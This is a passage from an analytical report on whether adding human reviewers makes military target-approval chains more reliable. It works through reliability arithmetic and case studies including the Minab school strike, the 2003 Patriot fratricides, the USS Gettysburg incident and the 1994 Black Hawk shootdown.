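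There were too few of those analysts even before the software arrived. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it did not have enough analysts to process it, which is why he favors using AI in target selection. Last month's image of the ambulances is the kind of information he means, and software that searched the archive for every target on a list might find it sooner than a tired analyst would. Maven's users would benefit only if the software compared new images with old entries instead of treating the old entries as correct.

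## How much reliability does each extra reviewer add?

If a commander did find more analysts, each could check what the building in pairing 23 is used for today. How much safer each analyst would make the plan can be estimated with simple arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on what the commander assumes about the analysts. The numbers below are invented, like the plan, except where a source is named.

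### Reviewers whose misses are unrelated

If a reviewer who opens the archive overlooks a bad pairing 20 percent of the time, as in the cascade example, and reviewers' misses are independent, then two reviewers both miss it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and three all miss it 0.8 percent of the time. In general, n reviewers who each have a miss rate of p all miss it pⁿ of the time. If 1,000 plans each wrongly target one clinic, 200 clinics would be bombed with one reviewer, 40 with two and 8 with three. The second reviewer therefore prevents 160 strikes, the third prevents 32 and a fourth would prevent about six.

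Engineers reason about spare parts the same way. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Two circuits fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. The calculation works because one circuit's failure does not affect the others.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) recounts how NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. If 100 reviewers had each had a 1 in 20 chance of noticing the fault, independently of one another, the chance that all of them missed it would have been less than 1 percent. Most of them probably either never examined the switches or relied on the same documents. Norman suspects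 that having so many reviewers was part of the problem and that fewer would have caught more. One crash isn't enough evidence for that, especially since the faults that large reviews catch rarely make the news.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983) sets out five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second person fails after the first has failed. In the table, N is the miss rate of a reviewer whom nobody else has influenced, here 20 percent. The last column assumes that the third reviewer depends on the second just as the second depends on the first.

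| Dependence | Next reviewer's miss rate after a miss | With N = 20% | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% | 7.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of THERP's dependence equations are versions of one formula with different weights. Under high dependence, the second reviewer is assumed to repeat the first one's miss half of the time and check normally the other half. The repeat rate is one time in seven under moderate dependence and one in 20 under low dependence.

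Low dependence matters more when reviewers are careful. It makes little difference in the table because these reviewers miss so much on their own. If each missed only 1 percent of bad pairings, two independent reviewers would both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence would raise that to about six, and high dependence to about 50.

The weights are close to guesses. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

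Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to measure dependence, using student operators' errors in raising the power of a simulated reactor. They calculated how often a student who had failed one step also failed a later one. For the eight pairs of steps they list, the estimated weight runs from about 20 to 100 percent, all above the handbook's moderate level of 14 percent.

These estimates are probably too high. Each rests on only one or two students who failed both steps, out of 12 to 16. The calculation also assumes that an uninfluenced student would fail one step in 1,000, but these students failed the earlier step of each pair 6 to 33 percent of the time. On that assumption, a student who failed a fifth of all steps at random would appear 20 percent dependent. The same student also performed both steps, so one person's confusion could cause both failures, whereas two reviewers would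 at least get confused separately.

Other things being equal, the study's estimate of dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different parts of the screen. This evidence is tentative, but if it carries over to reviewers, targeting staffs should have a second analyst start from a different display.

Newer methods rely less on choosing a level. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, advises analysts to begin by identifying what connects two possible failures. For an engagement plan, analysts would first ask whether the reviewers all rely on the same source to identify a building. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, released the final version of another method in 2025.

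### Errors that no reviewer can see

If they do, they are exposed to shared-source error, which is an error in data that every reviewer relies on. Suppose that for a fraction s of bad pairings, nothing the reviewers look at would reveal the problem. The reviewers can catch the rest, with unrelated misses as before. A bad pairing then gets through

s + (1 − s)pⁿ

of the time. If s is 0.3 and p is still 0.2, the result is 44 percent with one reviewer, 32.8 percent with two and 30.6 percent with three. It never falls below 30 percent, however many people sign.

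Better data can therefore help as much as adding a reviewer. If the staff halved s to 0.15, perhaps by displaying recent images beside old entries, a single reviewer would let 32 percent through, slightly less than two reviewers would with the old display.

It is hard to tell from two reviewers' results whether they are influencing each other or relying on the same bad data. In this example, one reviewer misses 44 percent of bad pairings, and a second misses 75 percent of those the first missed. Someone who knew only these figures could classify the dependence between the reviewers as slightly above "high" and calculate that a third reviewer would cut the joint miss rate to about 24 percent, but the true figure is 30.6 percent.

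Equipment has the same weakness. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes how volcanic ash made all four engines on an aircraft fail, which people had thought nearly impossible. In passages that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan describes how the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in the critical joint of its booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient. On Sagan's reading, the backup contributed to the disaster by making people willing to take a risk. A commander who sees five signatures might likewise accept an old database entry that would have seemed too risky with only one.

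An extra component can also introduce a new way to fail. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines too. Let f be the small chance that any one engine fails during a flight, and suppose that the plane can fly on one engine. A single-engine plane then crashes with probability f. With two engines the chance is about 0.8f, because either engine may fail in a way that disables the other, and with three it is about 1.2f. Two engines are therefore safest under these assumptions.

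A reviewer who can edit the plan might cause that kind of harm, for example by mistyping the coordinates of a correct target, but one who can only approve or hold back a pairing can't.

### When everyone eases off

Adding reviewers can also do harm by making the others work less hard. Sagan made this argument about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks led to calls for more security forces at American nuclear sites. In his example, each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

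Bunn's (2004) reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, starts with a lone guard who is 75 percent effective. It also proposes an alternative in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so each addition lowers individual effectiveness by less than the one before. The table shows both versions applied to reviewers, assuming their misses are unrelated apart from the drop in effort.

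| Reviewers | Each catches, losing 15 points per added person | Team catches | Each catches, multiplied by 0.85 per added person | Team catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Starting from 90 percent instead of 75 doesn't change the pattern much. Subtracting 15 points for each added person gives about 94 percent for two reviewers, 94 for three, 91 for four and 83 for five.

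The two versions agree that a second reviewer helps and that a fifth adds almost nothing or does harm, but they disagree about whether a large group's reliability collapses. Bunn thinks his version is more plausible because people experienced in securing dangerous sites often use many guards and evidently don't expect them to become useless. He also notes that no public data show how strong the effect is. Adding people can even raise individual effort. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, a captain might be more willing to object to a colonel's plan if another reviewer shared the doubt.

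Other researchers have also questioned how often redundancy backfires. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) argues that an earlier article, which others identify as Sagan's, overemphasized the pitfalls. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force and found that shirking made the force less efficient, while security declined mainly because terrorists infiltrated it. This result follows from the simulation's equations, so it clarifies Sagan's argument but doesn't test it.

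The chemical plant experiment in Berlin by Cymek and colleagues offers a rough check on the 15-point drop that Sagan assumed. The share of chambers that people checked was 19 points lower when they believed they had a partner, but Cymek's later mammogram experiment found no drop. Sagan's figure is within the range these experiments found for a second person. None of them included a third person, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of adding one.

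In the Berlin counts, the pairs covered 125 of the 144 chambers, about 12 fewer than two people would have covered at the solo rate if their skips were unrelated. Reduced effort accounts for the whole shortfall. Each partner checked 59 percent of the chambers, and at that rate, with unrelated skips, they would have covered about 119 together. They did slightly better than that, perhaps by chance, so the counts give no sign that partners tended to skip the same chambers. Neither partner could see the other's clicks, however. In a staff that passes verdicts down a chain, reviewers would probably both check less and tend to skip the same items.

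### Why a sensible reviewer might ease off

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that reviewers needn't be lazy for this to happen. Each member of a team chooses how carefully to look for errors. If an error gets through, everyone suffers the same penalty. A member therefore tries to keep this total as low as possible:

e·pⁿ·B + c(p)

Here e is the chance that there is an error, B is the penalty, and c(p) is the cost of the effort needed to lower one member's miss rate to p. Cheng proves that each member's miss rate rises as the team grows, because the others already catch most errors, so extra effort prevents less harm.

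The model also fits reviewers who fear no court-martial and only want the patients in the clinic to live, since a colleague's care protects the patients just as well as their own. But the result depends on the penalty being shared. A reviewer who had to answer for every personal miss, including the ones a colleague caught, would not have this reason to relax.

Whether extra reviewers make the team more reliable depends on how quickly the miss rate becomes harder to reduce. If every halving takes the same effort, as it would if each extra minute of searching had the same chance of revealing the problem, the formula gives the same team miss rate, pⁿ, for every team size. If one reviewer would choose a miss rate of 20 percent, two would choose about 45 percent each and three about 58 percent, and the clinic would be bombed 20 percent of the time in every case. The reviewers would have divided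 one person's work among themselves. Darley and Latané's seizure experiment had a similar result, since extra listeners did not make help more likely.

If each halving instead takes twice as much effort as the one before, larger teams do better. A bad pairing gets through 20 percent of the time with one reviewer, about 12 percent with two and about 9 percent with three. Adding reviewers makes the team worse only if each further halving takes less effort than the last, which is Cheng's mathematical condition in practical terms. That seems unusual, because reviewers tend to notice the obvious signs first and need longer to find the rest. Cheng emphasizes that redundancy can reduce reliability, but a small improvement looks more likely under the model.

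All of this applies to reviewers who ask the same question. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes cases in which reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes (the "weakest link"), or on the most effort anyone makes (the "best shot"). Two analysts who both check what a building is are close to the best-shot case, because only one of them needs to notice the ambulances. A chain of specialists is closer to the weakest-link case, since pairing 23 gets through whenever the intelligence analyst misses it.

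### The cost of another signature

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, organizations in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one unit can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

An approval chain in which every reviewer can stop a pairing is a hierarchy. In the cascade example, reviewers saw something odd in 8 percent of sound pairings. If each reviewer holds back every pairing that looks odd, and their impressions are independent, the results for the 40-pairing plan are as follows.

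| Reviewers | Bad pairing gets through | Sound pairings held back, out of 39 | Extra sound pairings held back per extra bad one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4% | 6.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.6 | 83 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 11.1 | 380 |

If either of two reviewers could approve a pairing alone, as in a polyarchy, almost no sound pairings would wait, but the bad pairing would get through 36 percent of the time.

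The last column shows how many times worse than a delayed strike a commander must consider a strike on a clinic for the newest reviewer to be worthwhile. Many people would accept 83 delays to save a clinic full of patients, but the choice is harder if the delayed targets include missile launchers about to fire. Shared-source errors raise the ratio further, because the extra reviewers hold back just as many sound pairings but catch fewer bad ones. With s at 0.3, the third reviewer holds back about 118 sound pairings for each bad one stopped.

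Holding back a pairing may only delay the strike, since someone could resolve the doubt within an hour. But if doubts almost always turn out to be groundless, people may start dismissing them. The pairs in the mammogram experiment also raised more false alarms than people working alone.

Each signature also takes time. If each check took as long as the nurses' double checks, three reviewers working in turn would need almost 13 hours for the 40 pairings. That might fit into a 72-hour planning cycle, but it would be too slow for a truck that a drone filmed a few minutes ago. The three could finish in a third of the time by working at the same time, but the chemical plant partners put in less effort when they worked that way.

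## What happened in real approval chains that let an error through?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military's records described the building as a military site. At least one analyst had noticed years earlier that the building had changed, but nobody corrected the record. The people who handled the target afterwards seem to have relied on the uncorrected record.

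The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the inquiry, who said they could not share everything. They described small decisions that added up and several missed chances to stop the strike.

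The case is close to pairing 23, except that in the invented plan the army had left. In Minab, the base next to the school still belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's military, and the attack hit at least six buildings there, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026). This made the error harder to see, because a reviewer who glanced at the area would have seen a real military compound.

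### The record that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the main target database, and one agency is responsible for keeping each entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Officers at Central Command then created the strike coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data, according to The New York Times (2026). Everyone further down the chain therefore started from the same entry.

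Early accounts differ on how the records described the building. One of the Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Later reports call it a naval facility. Any of these would have looked like a lawful target.

Satellite images contradicted the entry for about a decade. The table's first and last rows come from CNN's reporting, as relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The 2018 row comes from the Los Angeles Times and the others from The Washington Post.

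| Date | What the images show |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall cuts the school off from the base, and the school has its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground |
| 2022 | More walls, which separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | People apparently playing in the school yard |

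In 2019 an analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database, and the remarks never reached a commander, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and none of them updated the database either.

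The analyst used evidence independent of the database and noticed the bad pairing. The redundancy formulas assume that a reviewer who notices an error also stops it, but this analyst's noticing did not stop the error. The accounts do not cover what the later reviewers looked at or whether they could see the 2019 remarks. If they opened recent images, they had independent evidence too, and some of them may have noticed the school and assumed that somebody had already reported it. That would be the third of Darley and Latané's reasons for doing nothing, but no published account confirms it.

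The problems with target data predate Maven. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### Warnings that commanders passed over

CNN reported in July 2026 that the databases had marked some Iranian target records as out of date and in need of review. Straight Arrow News, summarizing that report, identifies two of these databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, a newer AI-powered platform meant to replace it. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on such targets anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency".

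Those sources also said that choice was made under pressure from Pentagon leaders, who kept pushing junior officers for more targets in the last days before the war. Analysts could not update the intelligence on every target, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most immediate threat to American forces. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), this left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified, and much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old.

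That order of work made some sense, because a launcher can move in an hour and its record goes out of date much faster than a building's. But the analysts ranked targets by the danger to their own side, and a building that has changed hands poses no danger to anyone's forces, so the school was bound to rank near the bottom.

The commanders had a notice that the record needed checking but, as far as the accounts show, no independent evidence about the school. If a large share of the opening targets carried the same notice, commanders could not have used it to tell which of them was a school. Someone would still have had to look at each one, and the commanders decided there was no time.

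Here, people overrode a machine's correct warning, which is the reverse of automation bias. Teaching them to trust computers less would not have helped.

### What staff expected of Maven

The school's entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software. These people expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but the officials could not say why.

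A person who believes that the software flags old records will take the absence of a flag to mean that a record is current. This is how omission errors arise, and a second reviewer with the same belief would make the same one. This explanation seems to conflict with CNN's report that warnings existed. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but did not carry over to the screen on which staff assembled the plan, but none of the accounts describes what a Maven user could see.

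It is harder to tell whether Maven had independent evidence. Satellite imagery is among its sources, so it may have had access to images of the play area. But the site was already classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it entered Maven. If the software didn't compare that classification with the images, its recommendation added a priority and coordinates to the old entry but no new evidence that the entry was correct.

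The software also reduced the time people spent on the list. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. These figures cover preparation, not the legal review or the commander's decision, so they don't show that anyone approved the school in minutes. But with hours to prepare the list, somebody might have asked about an old entry.

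### The last people who could have stopped it

Military lawyers review Central Command's target lists, and approval usually rests with a three-star commander, or someone higher for sensitive targets. No report has identified who approved the school as a target or described what the lawyers saw. Under the doctrine, they would have had the target folder and the intelligence staff's briefing, both of which depended on the database.

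Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers also normally confirm targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. Albergotti's sources said that without older images to compare with the current ones, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

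The reviewer could have been looking at a soccer pitch, and AP's satellite analysis found that the school had features visible from the air that could have identified it as a civilian site. But people notice such features more readily when they are looking for a school. A reviewer asked to confirm a naval facility is primed to see one, and a walled yard with markings on the ground does not rule out a base.

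No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Officials in the inquiry said that staff cuts had left Central Command's team with one person and that planners had decided not to involve the team. The review was optional but had become routine, and it was the check most likely to bring in evidence from outside the database. The officials said it remains unclear whether the review would have raised questions about the school. One person could hardly have mapped the surroundings of the first day's thousand targets in the time available, and even the full team would have had to choose among them.

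Two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with their forces. An Israeli check might have added another view, though perhaps not a fully independent one, because many of the locations on the two countries' lists came from Israeli intelligence.

The simplest independent evidence was public. The school had a website and years of photographs of its pupils online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. No account mentions anyone in the chain searching for the address.

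The main failure at Minab was that the analysts, the software and probably the lawyers all relied on the same entry in the shared data for the building's identity. Lack of time and the removal of the one specialist whose job was to look beyond that data made this worse. The accounts give no sign that anyone checked less carefully because others were also checking, but they could hardly show this, since nobody has published what each reviewer opened or for how long. Authority mattered in an unusual way, because the objection came from warnings in the databases, and people with the power to override them did so.

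### Human error or software error

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the analysts who built the target lists were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A former senior defense official cautioned the Post against jumping to conclusions about Maven, because the United States had spent decades compiling targets for a war with Iran and the compound was probably already among them. A former CIA director, quoted in NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026), said he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI.

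They are very likely right about where the error began, because the entry was wrong long before Maven became standard equipment. But Albergotti wrote in March, and the later evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong." The officials in the inquiry complain that people expected the software to catch an old error, and it didn't. They don't claim that the software invented the target.

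The outcome also casts doubt on the idea that AI would not have made the mistake, because the software in use recommended the site. Software that compared every target's current image with its database entry could well have found the school.

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its product was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Everyone quoted here has an interest. Palantir sells the system, the officials work for the department that misused or misunderstood it, and several of Albergotti's sources come from the community that built Project Maven or the target lists. Palantir's statement and the officials' account are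 compatible on one narrow point, since the company did not promise to catch stale intelligence and some staff thought that it would.

### The dead, and the unpublished report

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 and later 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. The independent counts are close to each other and to the officials' figure of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The independent counts are minimums, so they do not rule out the Iranian total, and an Iranian diplomat has said that searchers never recovered some of the children's bodies.

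The investigating officer, an Air Force general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April, which then stayed with Central Command for further review. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports that a US official attributed the delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Cohen also reports that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery. The official said the independent inquiry replaced it.

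That explanation has some merit, since the agency maintained the database and would have been examining its own part in the error. But Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the inquiry, so people still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. There was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report by early December 2026.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

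Air defense crews have much less time than targeting staffs. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which use radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed two allied planes and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait on March 23. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired after about a minute, as their rules for self-defense allowed.

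The query was a second check that did not depend on the flight path that had misled the software. But a friendly plane with a broken transponder would also fail to reply, and the board thought a power failure in the Tornado's equipment was likely. The battery could not easily check a third source, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it therefore had no direct data link to the wider picture of the airspace. The board also found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited a little longer to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

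On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to a ready state without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. By this account, there was no approval for a second person to question.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot's performance. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not come. Coalition flights outnumbered Iraqi ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to one. With so many friendly planes in view of so many batteries, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control.

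Scharre contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships. An Aegis captain can choose settings from manual control to fully automatic fire, and crews plan in advance which kinds of threat each setting will cover. A physical switch can block every launch. In Scharre's view, Aegis crews also train far more thoroughly on how the automation behaves, so they treat its settings as the captain's own decisions. The contrast rests largely on visits and interviews. The two systems also face different problems, since a battery on land may have thousands of friendly flights overhead, while a ship at sea often has a clearer view of what is around it.

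In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them.

In both Patriot cases the operators relied too heavily on a single classification, and in the Tornado's case the backup evidence was missing. Nothing suggests that the crews were inattentive. A second operator with the same training, looking at the same symbol, would probably have agreed to fire.

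### USS Gettysburg in 2024

More than three decades after the Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the carrier it was escorting, the Harry S. Truman. It happened on December 22, 2024, in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

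The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the crew had mistaken the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles, and that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available at the time. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the people in the ship's combat information center did not help him catch up. The investigation also cited too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Accounts of the report also describe faults in the equipment that helps the ship tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

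Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a subordinate speaking up, repeatedly if necessary, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The combat information center had many people who could do this, each with a screen, so it had the human redundancy that the copilots in Skitka's study were supposed to provide. Unlike the targeting staff at Central Command, some of them had access to information that contradicted the decision, because the escort knew about the carrier's flight operations.

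The main weak point here was the use of authority, and the data was a lesser one. Anyone on watch was formally allowed to object, but a junior would have had to do so within seconds, to a captain who believed that missiles were about to hit the ship. A wrong objection could have killed the crew. People on a targeting staff face less of this pressure, since delaying a strike on a workshop by a day rarely endangers anyone in the room.

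The carrier group's limited training together probably mattered too. A sailor who has heard the captain welcome a challenge in exercises has some idea of how the captain will respond to one in combat.

### Two Black Hawks in 1994

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and the helicopters were carrying officials who worked with the Kurdish population there. An AWACS, a radar plane with 19 crew members, was controlling the airspace. No software proposed the target or recommended a shot, so the case is a useful test of whether automation causes the failures described in this section.

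Scott Snook, a US Army officer who had himself survived a friendly-fire incident, analyzed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000), drawing on the official investigations. The fighter pilots picked up two slow contacts on radar and queried them electronically on two channels. On one, the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone because nobody had told their crews that a different code applied inside it. On the other, the lead pilot briefly got a friendly response.

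The lead pilot then flew past for a visual check and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made their outline somewhat like a Hind's. The lead asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered that he saw two helicopters, without saying what type. The lead took this as confirmation, and both men fired.

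The wingman's check was primed, like those of the nurses at the children's hospital, because he knew what answer the lead expected before he looked. Rank also mattered, because the wingman outranked the lead and commanded the squadron. Snook argues that each pilot relied on the other. The junior lead could assume that his commander would correct a mistake, and the commander could assume that the lead, who was in charge of the flight, had identified the helicopters properly.

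The AWACS crew had independent evidence that the helicopters were friendly. The helicopters had checked in with one of its controllers, and their friendly symbols had appeared on its screens. When the lead pilot first reported the contacts, a controller told him that the screen showed nothing there. After the pilot announced two Hinds, the controller only acknowledged the call. Nobody on the AWACS told the fighters that friendly helicopters were in the area.

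Snook explains this partly with Darley and Latané's research on bystanders. One controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for those inside it, with supervisors above both. Neither controller was clearly responsible for the helicopters, and each person had reason to think that somebody else was following them. The Army helicopters had also operated somewhat apart from the Air Force's system for years, so controllers were not used to tracking them closely. Snook calls this "practical drift", in which everyday habits slowly move away from written procedures until groups no longer understand what the others are doing.

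This case comes closest of the four to the laboratory findings on shared responsibility. The AWACS crew made too little effort, the pilots' checks were not independent of each other, and the wrong code disabled the one check that needed no human judgment. Snook's account of the AWACS is an interpretation, because he could not compare this crew with a smaller one. A lone controller who had lost sight of the helicopters might also have stayed silent.

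The case weakens any claim that removing the software would restore careful review. People misidentified the helicopters by eye and confirmed the mistake over the radio while 19 others listened or could have listened. Software adds speed and volume, and it can apply one old record to a thousand targets, but groups of people can confirm a mistake without it.

### The errors that reviewers caught

Investigators studied all four cases because every check failed and disaster followed. The cases can therefore show how reviewers fail, but not how often they fail or whether an extra reviewer usually helps.

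Suppose one staff makes 1,000 serious errors and its reviewers catch 99 percent, while another makes 20 and its reviewers catch half. Each ends up with ten wrongful strikes. Investigators would write ten reports on each staff, and the reviewers would appear useless in all 20, even though one team had stopped 990 strikes and the other ten.

The errors that get investigated are also the most visible ones, and they may differ from the usual kind. At the Minab school there were pupils, parents with phones and a video showing a recognizable missile, and the military still hasn't published its findings. If a strike hit an empty warehouse that the database listed as an ammunition store, there would probably be no inquiry, and the intelligence staff might count the strike as a success.

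Hindsight also distorts how investigators read the record. Once they know that a building was a school, the soccer pitch and the 2019 remark seem like obvious clues. The analysts had thousands of other entries, some with remarks and odd features that meant nothing. To judge whether the reviewers were careless, an investigator would need to know how many similar signs turned out to be false alarms.

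Some evidence of successful checks must exist. Albergotti's military sources said that a target identified as a school comes off the list, which implies that this has happened, but nobody has published how often. The observers in the children's hospital could compare doses with and without a second check because they recorded every dose, including the correct ones. The equivalent for targeting would be a count of every pairing that a reviewer sent back, with the reason and what the building turned out to be. The analyst's 2019 remark would have been an entry in that count, but it became public only because the strike went ahead.

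## Which team structures make reviewers catch more errors?

Experiments and the practices of hospitals, airports and nuclear plants are a better guide than accident reports to which arrangements of reviewers work. They suggest seven changes that a targeting staff could make. Nobody has published a test of any of these changes on a targeting staff, and the usefulness of each depends on whether the reason it works elsewhere also holds for a list of strikes.

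### Recording a judgment first

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing anyone else's can't simply go along with theirs. For pairing 23, an analyst would receive the coordinates and the image archive but no description, and would write down what is there. The screen would then show the database's answer, "army vehicle workshop". *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on checking in high-hazard industries, describes a stricter version from the nuclear industry, in which time and distance separate the checker from the person who did the work.

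The experiments on blind checking favor having reviewers decide before they see an earlier verdict, since second checkers who could not see the first verdict kept up their effort. This order also seems to help when the first verdict comes from a machine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than written explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a commander who introduces this order can expect complaints.

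Blind reviewers can still miss the same things. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes a study of chest scans in which one radiologist found 54 percent of the nodules and two reading independently found 67 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, two would have found 79 percent. In another study, a second reader raised detection from 50 to 63 percent, where unrelated misses would have given 75. In both, the second radiologist missed almost three quarters of what the first had missed, which matches "high" dependence in the nuclear handbook. Neither reader influenced the other, but some nodules are hard for anyone to see, and some converted clinics will be too.

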